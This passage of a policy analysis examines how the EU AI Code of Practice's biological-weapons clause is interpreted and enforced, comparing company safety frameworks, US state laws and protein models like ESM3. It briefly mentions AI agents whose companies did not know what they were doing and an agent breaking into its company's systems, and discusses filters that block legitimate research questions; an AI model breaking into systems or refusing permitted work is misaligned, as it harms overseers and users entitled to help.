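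The report makes nine recommendations and names five priorities. GovAI says that companies could use the recommendations to meet the Code's general requirements, and that some also depend on action by the AI Office, such as issuing new guidance or revising the Code. Comparing the five priorities with the Code's text suggests which ones depend most on the AI Office.

Linking each capability threshold to named responses would probably need the least change, since Measure 1.1 already has companies describe in their Frameworks the safeguards they would need at each tier. A company could do this now by replacing a general promise with a list of specific responses. Reporting how well safeguards resist misuse would probably also need little change, since Measure 7.3 already covers the limitations of safeguards. Comparable results, however, would require an agreed test.

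Evaluating trusted access separately goes a little further, because the Code doesn't clearly require a separate justification for the version that vetted scientists use. The AI Office could issue guidance that interprets the existing text as requiring one. If it examined trusted-access programmes closely, companies might choose more carefully whom to admit, or they might admit fewer people.

Monitoring, escalation and incident reporting also seem suited to guidance. The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but in biology it is hard to say when an incident has occurred. A user who obtains a dangerous protocol and does nothing with it has caused no harm yet, and a company might reasonably disagree with the AI Office about whether to report the case.

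A standard format for reporting uplift is the hardest of the five to reconcile with the present text, because the Code lets each company choose the form of its risk estimate. Guidance could recommend one format, but making it binding would probably require a revised Code. A standard format would also change the clause more than any of the other four, because it would force a decision on the baseline. Companies can't report uplift in the same way while their baselines differ.

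GovAI's proposals would make the companies' judgements easier to compare, but a common format wouldn't show which judgement was right. GovAI also belongs to the consortium that won the CBRN tender, so it has a professional interest in more testing and reporting. The proposals still deserve consideration because they describe real gaps in the text, but GovAI's interest is a reason to want comments from people outside this small group of organisations.

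### Guidance or a new Code

Guidance is the quicker route. According to Virkkunen, the AI Office's August requests included guidance on how companies should carry out external evaluations. The Commission also publishes legal studies of individual commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the commitment's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

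A similar study of the CBRN clause could propose a baseline for "significantly", explain "accidents" and state whether a digital genetic sequence counts as a "material". It would have no legal force, but a signatory that ignored it would need a good explanation if the AI Office asked. This makes guidance attractive to a regulator. It is somewhat risky for everyone else, because a few officials and contractors could settle the meaning of the clause without the wide consultation used to draft the Code, and researchers outside the EU might not hear about it until afterwards.

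Revising the Code would probably be slower and more open, judging by how the first version was drafted. A revision could add a standard format or a minimum threshold, restore the December 2024 note on legitimate research, or limit how many harmless questions a filter may block. That limit would help the virologist more than any enforcement power could. But companies sign voluntarily, so they would have some influence over a stricter text, as they did over the first one. A company could also decline to sign and show compliance by other means, and the AI Office would then have to argue with each such company separately.

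### Staff, secrecy and reliance on the companies

The AI Office may lack the people to use its powers fully. Pisonero Hernández reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. If those 40 only supervised the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, there would be four people per company, or one for each specified risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

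The AI Office also needs people who know enough about biology, statistics and AI models to tell a company that its uplift study was badly designed. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. When enforcement began, the Commission announced that Professor Abate, a computer scientist from Oxford, was moving to the AI Office. The consortium and the scientific panel can supply biological expertise, but the more the AI Office depends on them, the more of the interpretation happens outside it. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluations need expertise and time.

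Secrecy limits outside scrutiny of both the companies and the regulator. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider and share it with the panel. The rules still give weight to trade secrets, as Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025) explains. The Commission didn't publish the full list of companies that received the August requests. If the Commission reached a view on a company's biological tier, the public might learn of it only through a change in the company's published policy or in its chatbot's answers.

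The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. An official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a data summary the Act requires, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex. The binding requests make it harder for providers to withhold information, but they help only if the AI Office knows what to ask. In November, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

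The same weakness is likely to be worse in biology. A company may notice an AI agent breaking into its systems and tell a journalist, but the only record of a chatbot giving someone dangerous help with a virus may be in the provider's logs. The AI Office would see that record only if the provider recognised the problem and reported it.

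## Whether companies apply the European rule to every user

The AI Office can question and fine companies that sell models in Europe, and it can test those models, but it has no power over what the companies offer in Kenya. Its interpretation of the biological clause will affect the virologist in Nairobi only if a company finds it easier or safer to keep the same safeguards for everyone.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave this process its name. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can spread its standards abroad without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. The theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, regulated targets that can't move away, and a product that is costly to split by region.

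In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung adapted these conditions to the proposed AI Act. They treated the effect as a matter of degree, so one part of a law might spread while another stayed in Europe. They thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act and possible for the large general models behind many AI products. Anderljung later helped draft the Code's safety chapter as a vice-chair.

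### How well the conditions fit biology

The European market is large enough to give companies a reason to comply. Biologists are a small part of it, but companies sell them the same general model they sell to students and banks, so a company that left the market to avoid the biological clause would lose all of those customers.

Worldwide adoption is also easier when there are few sellers. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that a handful of multinational companies can all adopt a European standard worldwide without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, which Google and Facebook implemented worldwide. The biological clause is similar, since it is part of a voluntary code whose chairs expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk duties.

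Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. For Siegmann and Anderljung, it includes both the expertise to write good rules early and the ability to punish companies that ignore them. Europe wrote its rules early, but it has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The unit reportedly had 40 this year.

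Strictness is the hardest condition for the clause to meet. A European rule can change what companies do elsewhere only if it requires more than they would do anyway. The Code requires little that is specific about the content of biological safeguards, because each company sets its own tiers and chooses which topics its model refuses. The procedural parts are stricter, since few companies would choose to report to a regulator before each release or give outside evaluators free access to a version with minimal safeguards.

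Another condition is that the rule's targets can't move away. Europeans are unlikely to emigrate to get a better chatbot, but the virologist can switch to a more permissive one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected customers outside the EU to be more sensitive to any loss of quality, because products that comply with European rules compete there with products that don't. If enough biologists abroad switched, a company would have a reason to relax its filter outside Europe. Whether it did would depend on the last condition, the cost of splitting the product.

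### What a company can split by country

Siegmann and Anderljung compare compliance to a fork in the production process. If the fork comes early, such as when a company collects training data, the company maintains two separate products. A late fork can be very cheap. For example, Tesla used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

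Biological safeguards fork at different points, so the European rule could reach the virologist through one safeguard and miss her through another.

| Safeguard | How a company could split it | Would the virologist get the European version? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Train a second model | Almost certainly |
| Refusal training | Fine-tune and test a second version | Probably |
| Classifiers | Switch them off by account or location | Only if the company keeps them on |
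| Vetted access | Set different eligibility rules by country | It depends on the programme |
| Testing and reporting | There is little to split, since the tests cover the model itself | Yes, but she would not notice |

A data filter affects what the model learns, so its effects are fixed in the weights and apply wherever the model is used. Refusal training comes later and costs less to repeat, but a company that trained two versions for different regions would still have to test both and describe their differences to the AI Office. A classifier is separate software, and Anthropic already sells one model with two levels of safeguards under the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A company could use the same method to apply different safeguards in Kenya and France.

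The decision comes down to a comparison of costs. With one version worldwide, a company loses some customers abroad and pays to run the safeguards on foreign traffic. With two versions, it pays for the second one and risks putting users in the wrong group. It would keep a single version if:

**lost sales abroad + running costs abroad < cost of a second version + cost of errors**

A hypothetical company earns €20 billion a year, half of it outside the EU. Strict biological safeguards cost it 0.1% of its non-EU sales, or €10 million a year, and running them on non-EU traffic costs another €1 million a year. Training a second model without the data filter would cost €500 million, which the company would never pay to save €11 million a year. But switching off a classifier outside the EU might cost only €2 million a year, so the company would do better to use the classifier only in the EU.

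The risk of errors can reverse this. This company's maximum fine would be €600 million. If it thought there was a 2% chance each year that the AI Office would find the regional switch inadequate and impose that fine, the expected cost would be €12 million a year. Splitting would then cost €14 million a year, against €11 million for keeping the classifier on everywhere.

In these illustrative figures, the cost of a second version is almost enough by itself to make a company apply the European rule on training data to every user, but it gives a company little reason to do the same with classifiers. The virologist is most likely to notice a classifier, so the European rule has the least influence on the safeguard that affects her most directly.

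### Companies that have treated regions differently

Companies have sometimes kept whole products out of Europe. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, saying that the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. A year later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High for biology. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait for it, though OpenAI did not name biology as the reason.

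Siegmann and Anderljung had foreseen that developers might launch in other markets first. Such a delay works against a Brussels effect because, while European users wait, users in Nairobi, for example, get a product that the company has not yet adapted to European requirements.

When a company can't tell its users apart, a rule meant for some of them can affect others. The US order that led to the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality.

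Location is easier to check than nationality. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a good-faith check of a customer's internet address to be enough for most products, which would keep the cost of offering a separate EU version low. Such a check may be enough for a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine, but it is less convincing for a biological safeguard, because the people the safeguard is meant to stop have a strong reason to lie about where they are.

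### Why a filter for Europe alone would not protect Europe

An engineered epidemic could begin anywhere and reach Europe within days. If a company filtered only questions from users in the EU, someone planning an attack could use the unfiltered version from another continent, or stay in Europe and disguise their location. Some of the users whose projects Anthropic described in September 2026 had disguised their locations.

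The Code's wording also makes a Europe-only filter difficult to defend. Measure 4.1 covers the systemic risks "stemming from the model", wherever its users are. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attempts to get around them, given how the company distributes the model. A signatory would struggle to convince the AI Office that its safeguards were robust if users could remove them by changing an internet setting.

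A biological safeguard can't protect Europeans if the company does something different in Kenya. For biology, this is a stronger reason for uniform safeguards than the cost of treating regions differently. It doesn't apply to every European rule, since a copyright policy or a privacy notice can protect Europeans even if the company has a different one elsewhere.

However, the same reasoning would apply if there were no European rule. A company that worried about an epidemic for its own reasons, or because of American law, would also want the filter on everywhere. If the virologist and a colleague in Paris get the same refusal, that suggests the company takes biological risk seriously, but it doesn't show whose rule it is following.

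### Which came first

Comparing the dates of the company documents and the European texts helps show whether the Code changed anything. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives dates for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The change log in Anthropic's policy covers that policy's later versions.

| Date | Companies | European rule |
|---|---|---|
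| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| July 2024 | | The AI Office opens its call for participants in drafting the Code |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | |
| November and December 2024 | | First and second drafts |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Third draft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2; it activates stronger biological safeguards | |
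| July 2025 | Meta, version 1.1, four days after the final Code | Final Code, 10 July |
| August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Duties apply to new models |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0, without the pledge to pause | |
| August 2026 | | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |

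The main evidence against crediting the Code is that Anthropic introduced safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, seven weeks before the final Code was published. It did so under its own policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help beginners with weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, access controls and security measures.

The clause's wording also has American precedents. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set its threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire such weapons. The Code's phrase about lowering "barriers to entry" is close to both, although it came through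 the AI Act's recitals.

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its own policy. This account flatters Anthropic, but others broadly agree. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the policy as the first framework of its kind. They count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and write that these served as a foundation for the European rules and for laws in California and New York. Both work at GovAI, where Anderljung also worked when he wrote his 2022 forecast.

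*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' existing practices with the Code's safety measures. Such a comparison is only useful if companies already have many practices to compare. The drafters' criteria for listing risks had also favoured risks that companies were already testing for.

The order of events doesn't rule out European influence, however. Companies were commenting on drafts from November 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have revised their policies the following spring in anticipation of the Code. But anticipation can hardly explain Anthropic's first policy of September 2023, because the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models.

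### What would show European influence

The most direct evidence would be a company's own explanation. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory that updates its Framework to include a change log describing "how and why" it did so, and then to give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. An entry that read "lowered the biological tier after discussion with the AI Office" would settle the question for that company, but the public would see it only if the company published the log.

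Outsiders can more easily compare signatories with non-signatories. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. Meta still published a framework with a threshold for biological weapons, which suggests companies write such thresholds without the Code. This is weak evidence, though, because Meta has to comply with Article 55 anyway, and the companies that signed may have been those that already had most of the required policies.

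Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the Code's safety chapter, but in the July 2026 retest by Marshall and colleagues, Google's model had become stricter about dangerous biological prompts, while OpenAI's and xAI's had become less strict. If the Code determined how strict the companies' models were, the models would probably not have moved in opposite directions.

The strongest sign of European influence is outside biology. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code, but presented it as the result of its own research. Anthropic's compliance framework appears to have moved in the same direction. When Anthropic published it for California's law in December 2025, the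 announcement did not mention manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic described a framework covering all four of the Code's risks.

The December announcement may have been incomplete. Still, European influence should be easiest to see in manipulation, because the Code went further there than at least some companies wanted. In biology, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds before July 2025, so their published documents might look much the same even if the Code strengthened their commitment.

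Anthropic's decisions about Fable 5 also suggest that the company itself was the main influence. It based the strict filter of June 2026 on its own assessment of the model and relaxed the filter in August, the month the Commission gained the power to fine the company.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The Code could also influence companies by preventing them from weakening their policies. Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026 while it was a signatory, which is the best available test of this.

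Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The version of its policy in force from March 2025 (Anthropic) still opened with this pledge, which many people understood as a commitment to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted the pledge.

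The company argued that it could not solve the problem alone, and that if it stopped while competitors continued, less careful developers would lead the field. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic is more honest about this in the new policy, but worry that the policy makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

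For biology, the changes were smaller:

- Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and committed to them whatever its competitors do.
- It moved stronger security standards, meant to stop states from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to consider them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

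The third change would have caused problems under the Code if this had been Anthropic's only policy, since the CBRN clause covers all four kinds of weapon. But Anthropic's compliance framework still covers radiological and nuclear threats. EU law therefore probably did keep that coverage in place, although California's law also covers those weapons, and Anthropic has said the framework is meant to meet that law and "other regulatory requirements".

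Companies may increasingly work with two documents like this, a voluntary policy they can rewrite as they like and a compliance framework they must provide to regulators. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, describes a similar pair at OpenAI, where a Frontier Governance Framework restates the company's preparedness work in more legal language.

### What Measure 4.2 still requires

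Measure 4.2 of the Code closely resembles the pledge. Signatories will "only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The measure makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic has a model that could help a well-funded team create a new pathogen, the model's safeguards aren't good enough to prevent this, and a rival has already released something similar. Under version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report, one of its regular public assessments, stating that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high but that its own model would add little, and then release the model. If the decision to release relied partly on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose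 the board, would first have to approve the report.

Under the Code, it would have several options:

- It could hold the model back everywhere until it had better safeguards.
- It could release the model only outside the EU. European users would go without, while the virologist would get the model with its weaker safeguards.
- It could tell the AI Office that the risk was acceptable because its model added so little to what was already available.
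- It could withdraw from the Code and try to show compliance with Article 55 in some other way.

The third option is the most important weakness of Measure 4.2. The measure depends on whether the company finds the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.1 lets the company set the criteria. Anthropic could hold, without contradicting itself, that AI poses an unacceptable risk to the world and that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

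The Code gives the AI Office some arguments against this. A signatory must justify how its criteria ensure the risk is acceptable, and its tiers must depend on what the model can do. Appendix 2 also rules out using an existing model as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so a signatory couldn't use a reckless competitor's model there. The AI Office could argue that the same principle should apply under Measure 4.1, although the text doesn't say so.

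Measure 4.2 was not tested in February 2026. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards under its voluntary policy, so it did nothing that the measure would have prevented, and the Commission could not yet have fined the company for ignoring it. The measure will be tested when a signatory wants to release a model that fails the signatory's own criteria.

### The Code as a floor

The best argument for the Code is that it makes promises harder to withdraw. Anthropic could remove its pledge by publishing a new version of its policy. To drop the equivalent promise in Europe, it would have to leave the Code or persuade the AI Office that its new criteria were adequate. If it left, it would still be bound by Article 55 and would probably face more questions than before.

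A common rule also addresses the reason Anthropic gave for its change. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulatory input, according to Semafor. The Code comes close to providing that input because its commitments are the same for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A company that holds a model back under Measure 4.2 can expect the others to do the same in the same situation, to the extent that the AI Office enforces the Code.

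Two assessments written in July 2025, before anyone could observe how companies responded, expected an effect of this sort. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Code would give leading developers a strong incentive to adopt safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard that might indicate which norms would shape expectations worldwide.

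The floor would affect the virologist through the model as a whole. If the Code stopped a company from removing a data filter or releasing a model too early, people outside Europe would also benefit, unless the company released the model everywhere except the EU.

### The Code as a European stamp on Californian definitions

The opposite view is that the AI Office checks whether companies follow rules they wrote for themselves, and that its approval makes those rules look like public law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all based in California, wrote their biological thresholds before the Code was final. The Code then required signatories to have thresholds without saying what they should be.

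This account explains why the signatories' models differ so much and why companies accepted a clause that grew broader between the drafts, since a broad clause restricts a company little if the company decides what it means. It also casts doubt on the floor, because a company that can redefine its tiers can lower the floor. The rule about an unreached tier wouldn't prevent this, since a company could meet it by setting a tier so high that no model would reach it for years.

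For biology, the evidence up to autumn 2026 fits this second view better. Company decisions can explain the thresholds, the refusals and the most visible changes to the filters, while European influence appears mostly in the documents companies write for regulators. But a rule that at first only approves what companies already do can later become a minimum they have to meet. If the AI Office rejects a company's criteria even once, or if a company decides not to release a model because of Measure 4.2, the balance of evidence will change.

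A floor would not necessarily help the virologist get an answer. Under Measure 1.3, one ground for reassessing a Framework is that a company's safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A company that wanted to narrow an overly broad filter would therefore have to consider whether the change weakened its protection against misuse. The measure does not give a filter that blocks too many legitimate questions as an example of a ground for reassessment.

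## Laws and AI models outside the European definition

Other governments could spread the European clause by copying it into their own laws, even if companies don't voluntarily apply it abroad. American law matters most because most of the leading chatbot companies are American. Three US states have passed laws on the same risk since the Commission published the Code.

### How American states define the harm

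California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The Californian text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

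The model must also have done one of three things. The one that covers biology is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who wants to make or release a CBRN weapon. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

| | The Code | California, New York and Illinois |
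|---|---|---|
| Event | Attacks or accidents | Creation or release of a weapon |
| Help from the model | Significantly lowers barriers to entry or increases impact | "Expert-level assistance" |
| Size of the harm | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Help available elsewhere | No stated baseline | Does not count if a source other than a foundation model offers it |
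| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Release the model only if the risk is acceptable | Publish a risk framework and follow it |

If a student followed a chatbot's advice and a virus escaped and infected thousands of people, the Code would cover the outbreak because it refers to accidents. The biological part of the American definition would not, because nobody had made a weapon. An attack that injured 30 people would also fall outside the American definition, unless it caused enormous damage to property. Under the Code, a company would have to argue about whether harm on that scale was systemic.

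The laws' definitions leave "expert-level assistance" as open to interpretation as "significantly". A chatbot that explains basic methods to a beginner about as well as a good teaching assistant could lower a barrier to entry without reaching the level of an expert. But the phrase might also cover any help that an expert would normally provide, which would include much of what a teaching assistant does.

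The American laws define the baseline for measuring risk more clearly than the Code does. They exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model, so a company can't excuse dangerous help by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same help. OpenAI uses a similar baseline, the tools available in 2021.

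The exclusion could help the virologist in Nairobi. Under Californian law, a chatbot adds no catastrophic risk by repeating a journal article's explanation of why one strain infects human cells more easily than another. But if the chatbot combined twenty articles into one explanation written for her strain, a company could reasonably doubt whether the public already had that information in a substantially similar form.

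The definition doesn't specify which questions a company's model should refuse. The state laws require a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds itself. So American companies decide how much help their models may give, as they do under the Code. The state laws also lack an equivalent of the Code's Measure 4.2, which bars a signatory from proceeding with a model unless it has judged the model's risks acceptable.

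The penalties are smaller too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Commission's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

The American laws give the public more information than the Code, which requires at most a published summary of a company's Framework or Model Report. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. They must also publish any general restrictions on the model's use and give people a way to contact them. The virologist in Nairobi could read these documents and write to the company, but the company would not have to change its answer.

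Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework, so a company with a very loose biological threshold could still pass.

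### Where the American wording came from

California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code, and enacted it less than three months after the final version. The law's text shows no sign of European influence, although the timing would have allowed it. Its findings refer to the frameworks that major developers had already adopted voluntarily and to a report on frontier AI that the governor had commissioned. Its phrase "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

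New York's law then moved closer to California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a compromise that replaced much of the text but kept several of New York's own provisions.

Illinois was the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). California's definition of biological harm, rather than the EU's, has therefore spread to other states.

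### Whether any law accepts the Code

The three US state laws have no provision for counting compliance with the Code towards a company's duties. They allow a developer to meet their rules on reporting serious incidents by following equivalent federal rules that a state agency has approved, but they have no similar provision for European rules.

California's law requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "international standards", and a company could mention the Code there. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, taking international standards into account. This task does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

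Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), did refer to Europe directly. Introduced that February as SB 3444, it would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people through a biological weapon. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

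A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for codes of practice. If someone had used a signatory's chatbot to plan an attack that killed 200 people in Chicago, the company's European commitments could have helped protect it from liability in Illinois, provided it had not been reckless.

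The bill would have made signing the Code more valuable to American companies. But it would have accepted compliance with European requirements without copying the European definition, and it offered an agreement with a federal agency as an alternative. It was also a poor match for the Code, because a signatory can withdraw at any time. The framework law that Illinois signed in July took the Californian route.

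### South Korea, Brazil, China and Washington

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets special duties for the most powerful systems, and its implementing decree puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the American states do. Companies with systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The Act itself doesn't define biological harm.

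Brazil's proposed AI law uses terms closer to the EU's. The bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, classifies AI systems by risk and uses the term "systemic risk" for general-purpose systems. The Senate voted seven months before the final Code was published, and the bill then needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies. Even a law that closely copied the AI Act's articles would omit the biological clause, because the EU put that clause in the Code's appendix.

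A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or obtain biological weapons. This is close to the Code's phrase about "barriers to entry", but the framework came out two months before the Code's first draft. The similarity may come from the AI Act's recital, the American order of 2023, or shared research. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

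The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The firm describes his administration as hesitant to impose prescriptive rules but increasingly willing to engage with frontier AI. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the Californian definition may not be secure. Federal agencies can still act abruptly, as the Commerce Department did when it cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models.

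So far, none of these governments appears to have copied the Code's biological clause into law. Several use similar ideas because they draw on the same American policies, company frameworks and weapons research as the Code. There is therefore little evidence of a de jure Brussels effect for biology. A law modelled on SB 3444 would be a partial example, because a foreign government would be relying on a European text.

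### The case of ESM3

The European definition also has gaps within Europe, such as biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used some of these models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development.

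ESM3 is a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. It works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies what they know about a protein, and ESM3 predicts the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download it for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's own service, which has safety filters.

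In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argued that the EU should regulate models like ESM3 but currently doesn't. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they did not test it in experiments. Other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

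The legal argument is that the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover a specialised model, however dangerous. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not specify whether many different tasks within protein science would be enough.

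The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act are more specific. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's rationale is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that "language" here means human language, which ESM3 does not generate.

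They also state that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the guidelines' compute test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, gives about the same figure for the largest model, which seems more likely. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. The paper gives 771 billion tokens of training data:

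**smallest model: 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6 × 10^21 operations**

**largest model: 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations**

The second result is within a factor of about two of the published figure, while the first is far below it. The downloadable version may therefore fail the compute test as well as the language test. That makes the argument weaker for this version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most because anyone can copy it.

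### What the text of the Act allows

The Act ranks above the guidelines, and its Recital 98 can be cited against them. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if developers trained them on large amounts of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. ESM3 learns this way, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters.

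Recital 110, the source of the Code's biological clause, is about weapons and doesn't limit the danger to models that write text. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, gives biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it has not reached 10^25 operations. The guidelines state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

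These passages don't settle the matter. Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples of general-purpose models. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII could describe a chatbot that can also read genetic data. Article 51 applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so the Commission would have to decide that protein science is broad enough to make a model general-purpose before it could use the annex to designate one.

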